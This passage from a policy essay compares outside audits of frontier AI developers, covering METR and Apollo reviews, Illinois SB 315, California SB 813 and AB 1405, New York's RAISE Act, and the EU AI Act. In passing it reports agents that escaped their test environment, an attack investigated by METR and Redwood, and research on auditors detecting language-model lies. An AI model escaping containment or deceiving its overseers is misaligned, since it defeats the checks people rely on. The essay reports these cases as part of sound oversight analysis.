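The acceleration study falls between the first and second levels. METR saw a lot of private information and questioned staff, but only on one subject, for eleven weeks, and mostly through data that Anthropic had prepared. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will probably fall between the same two levels. Apollo has deep access on four claims, but OpenAI selects the models and records, and the rule on attestation leaves part of the evidence under OpenAI's control.

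METR's embedded team comes closest to the second level, though its lasting presence resembles the higher ones. With access like an employee's, it could look for problems such as the missing biological filter even if Anthropic hadn't thought to ask about them. It had published no findings under these terms by the end of November, so this is a judgement about what it may do. The team can verify that Anthropic does what it says, but there is still no agreed standard to judge the company against, so if the team thinks a practice is inadequate, it can offer only its opinion.

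None of these arrangements approaches the fourth level. OpenAI at first planned two days for METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers noticed gaps in the data. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, and the gaps may have been an oversight. But a team that missed the gaps would have written its report without those transcripts.

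## Laws that require an outside check of the reports

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside evaluators access and can stop doing so. By December 2026, Illinois was the only American state to require outside audits of large developers, and those audits don't begin until 2028. The European Union instead gave its own officials the power to demand a developer's evidence.

### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

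Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the law follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue, its transparency reports and its ban on false statements. The Illinois law also requires an audit, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

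The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer told the public the truth. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

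The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The developer may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. A developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. No official has to approve the choice, nobody repeats part of the auditor's work, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

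The auditor's access could be very good. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. However, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The act also mentions only materials, which an auditor could argue include the model itself and conversations with staff, but a developer could disagree.

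The auditor then signs a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they ask to see the report, the act again gives them access "with redactions". The drafters exempted unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so they seem to have expected officials to hold a full copy sometimes. But the Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to get one from an unwilling developer.

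The Attorney General can sue a developer that broke its framework, made a false statement or had no audit. A bad audit is not itself an offence. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As under SB 53, bad publicity may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called his bill, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor or "undergo a covered AI audit".

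SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free of the assessed company's control, and it must write procedures for suspending organizations that mislead it. A designated organization will report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any particular developer.

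Under an earlier version of the bill, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write two levels of audit standards, a legal minimum and a more demanding one, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for audits, but they also can't use a certificate from an auditor they selected to shield themselves from injured people's claims.

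The other bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement. They must also describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

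The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. An early version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job at the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they could join it the day after signing the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period both for auditors who join a company and for company staff who become auditors.

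Under California's AB 1405, an auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois has no way to punish a bad auditor. But a developer in California can avoid the whole system by never commissioning an audit.

### New York: an oversight office

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them against its records. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that changes the governor negotiated with the legislature before signing the act brought it close to SB 53.

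The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Staff who deal with frontier developers all year may notice a suspicious change that a general prosecutor would miss. The department also supervises banks, so it is used to asking companies difficult questions. But the office still relies on the reports developers send it, and its value will depend on how many technical experts it can hire and how much it can persuade developers to show them.

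### The European Union: officials who can ask for the evidence

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that year. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and demonstrate compliance another way.

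Under the code, a developer must send a full model report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to complete it. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercial secrets from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards.

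European officials should therefore routinely receive the kind of material that METR could read at Anthropic only under a special agreement. If a company had told them privately that its speed-up was just below 2, they could have compared that figure with the public wording.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model alongside the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to one whose risks the developer has already assessed. The second applies if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because so few evaluators are available, a developer might use the second exception often. The developer also picks the evaluators, who test the model but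 do not audit the company's other claims.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can extend to source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 3 per cent would be about $138 million, far above SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also impose such a fine on a developer that gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

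These powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. For years, the FDA had the power to fine sponsors but collected nothing.

| | Who checks | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may see | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted | Summary and redacted audit report | Attorney General can sue over the underlying violation |
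| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside auditor, if the developer wants one | The developer | Whatever the two agree | Nothing required about a particular audit | The developer decides what to do |
| New York RAISE Act | No required outside check | Not applicable | Not applicable | The developer's own reports | Attorney General can sue over a known violation |
| EU AI Act and code | External evaluators and the AI Office | The developer for evaluators, the Commission for its own experts | Full model report, and on demand documents, the model and source code | Summary, where necessary | Orders to change or withdraw the model, and fines |

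### Washington's voluntary accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor sounds similar to the Illinois audit, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor would break a promise to the president, much as critics accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

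Federal legislation, such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives, is still only proposed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. The Illinois act lets a developer follow federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could still override the states directly, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

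### Following one false claim

Suppose a developer sells a model through 20 platforms. On 1 March 2027 it releases a new version and states in its transparency report that its biological filter runs on all 20. The claim is false because someone left the filter off on one platform, but nothing in the published documents contradicts it.

In California, an official who reads the report finds nothing wrong, because it is on time and contains the required summaries. The Attorney General could subpoena the company's logs but has no reason to suspect the company. The same is true in New York, unless the new office asks about each platform. A customer on the unprotected platform might notice that the model answers dangerous questions, but only if the customer asks one.

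California's new auditor laws help only if the developer volunteers for an audit. A developer that made an honest mistake might do so, learn about the gap and close it, but one that knew the claim was false would have no reason to volunteer. If it commissioned an audit anyway, it could keep the result private, though AB 1405 would require the auditor to keep the evidence for at least ten years, and a prosecutor might later obtain it.

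A routine check is most likely to catch the claim in Illinois, but not soon. The developer's first audit might finish on 1 December 2028, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish. By then the platform could have been open for 22 months. The auditor could also miss the faulty platform. If it examines 5 of the 20 platforms at random, it has only a 25 per cent chance of including the faulty one. Asking for the number of blocked requests on every platform would probably expose the problem at once.

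Even then, the auditor has to decide whether leaving the filter off on one platform in 20 is a "material" deviation. If that platform has few customers, an auditor who wants to keep the contract may conclude that the developer has substantially complied. A more demanding auditor would report that the filter was off, and the Attorney General could read that finding unless the developer managed to redact it. If the developer honestly and reasonably believed its statement, the mistake would not violate the ban on false statements. But if its framework promised to run the filter everywhere, the developer would still have broken that promise.

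In Europe, the AI Office would receive a longer report by the release date. If the developer repeated its claim there, officials would have no more reason to doubt it than Californians did. External evaluators testing the main product would find a working filter. The office would discover the gap only if it asked for figures from each platform, which it could do in the first week and without suspecting a violation. A developer that knew about the gap would then have to admit it or risk a much larger fine for misleading the Commission. European officials can therefore act much sooner than an Illinois auditor, but no rule requires them to ask for these figures, whereas the Illinois auditor must conduct an audit every year.

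### Are mandatory audits premature?

The most practical objection to the Illinois law is that hardly anyone can do the required audits well. If auditing each of ten developers took as much work as Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, the audits would take 20 person-years of work every year. That is a small amount for an ordinary profession but a large one for a field in which a few non-profits do most of the serious work. Supporters can reply that the shortage will last as long as developers don't need auditors. Illinois gave the market about 18 months to prepare, and guaranteed yearly demand is a good reason to start an audit firm.

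Accountants could fill part of the gap. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the new ones, so they can enter the field more easily. They are used to testing whether a control worked on every site and every day, which is the kind of check the false claim about the filter required. They would be much less useful for judging whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough. Illinois tries to prevent purely clerical audits by requiring auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

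The lack of standards is harder to fix. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but there is no accepted rule for how much catastrophic risk is too much. The auditor will therefore mostly check whether the developer followed its own framework. A company with strict promises could receive a worse audit result than a company with vague ones, which would strengthen the existing incentive under SB 53 to promise less.

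This is how an audit turns into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, call the danger of a "checkbox exercise" one of their most urgent challenges. They want a non-profit body to oversee auditors under standards approved by the government, similar to the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The commission that California dropped might have become a similar body. The working groups under SB 813, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may still produce useful standards, but these will be voluntary.

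I think a compliance audit is worth having even without a standard for acceptable risk. In the two clearest failures of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, a filter that was off for eleven months and agents that escaped from their test environment, the safeguards didn't do what the companies intended. An auditor doesn't need such a standard to notice that a safeguard isn't running. But readers would have to understand that "substantially complied" means the company did roughly what it promised, not that its model is safe.

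Developers also object that auditors could leak their secrets. The concern is real, because even someone who can only send a model questions may learn enough to copy some of its abilities or get around its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to find out how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how much of the audited model's internal workings it could see, and how many questions it could ask.

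Access to a model's internals helped more in some audits than in others. Asking more questions and using a larger auditing network mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Internal access also helped detect lies by four large language models, though less so for kinds of lies the auditor had not seen in training. The first two tests used small models built for the experiment, so they are weak evidence of exactly what access an auditor would need at OpenAI. They do suggest that a developer can sometimes protect its secrets by offering more data instead, but that this is a poor substitute when the auditor is checking whether the developer is cheating.

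The precautions in the Illinois law reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who can't copy documents or take notes will struggle to prove later what they saw. If California treated the same work as a covered audit, the auditor would also have to keep, for ten years, enough documentation to support the results, which could conflict with the Illinois precautions. A secure archive on the developer's premises might satisfy both laws if the developer could not alter it.

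Another objection is that rules like these favour large companies. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that a standard designed around the best-resourced developers still affects the start-ups that build on their models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common state template as the basis for a national standard, which fits the suspicion that the biggest companies can accept it.

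The Illinois audit applies only to a developer that has trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that uses someone else's model doesn't need one, though its supplier may pass on some of the expense. The burden is more uneven among the companies that are covered. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold and less than 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one earning $65 billion. Because a small developer can be just as dangerous as a large one, this is a better argument for sharing the expense than for exempting the smaller company. Perhaps larger companies could contribute more to a common fund, which could also choose the auditor and so deal with the conflict of interest that Illinois left in place.

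Illinois could adopt a fund with few changes to its law. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay the state their share of the expense of administering the act. The legislature would have to add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors.

There is also a case for waiting, because an audit law written in 2026 could easily be wrong about what auditors should examine in 2030. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that delay leave people exposed to serious harm. Audits are also one of the few ways to produce the evidence that legislators are waiting for, and SB 315 requires the state to recommend any changes to the act each year, starting on 1 January 2029. By then, some developers may have published only one audit, and others may still be waiting for their auditor's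 report.
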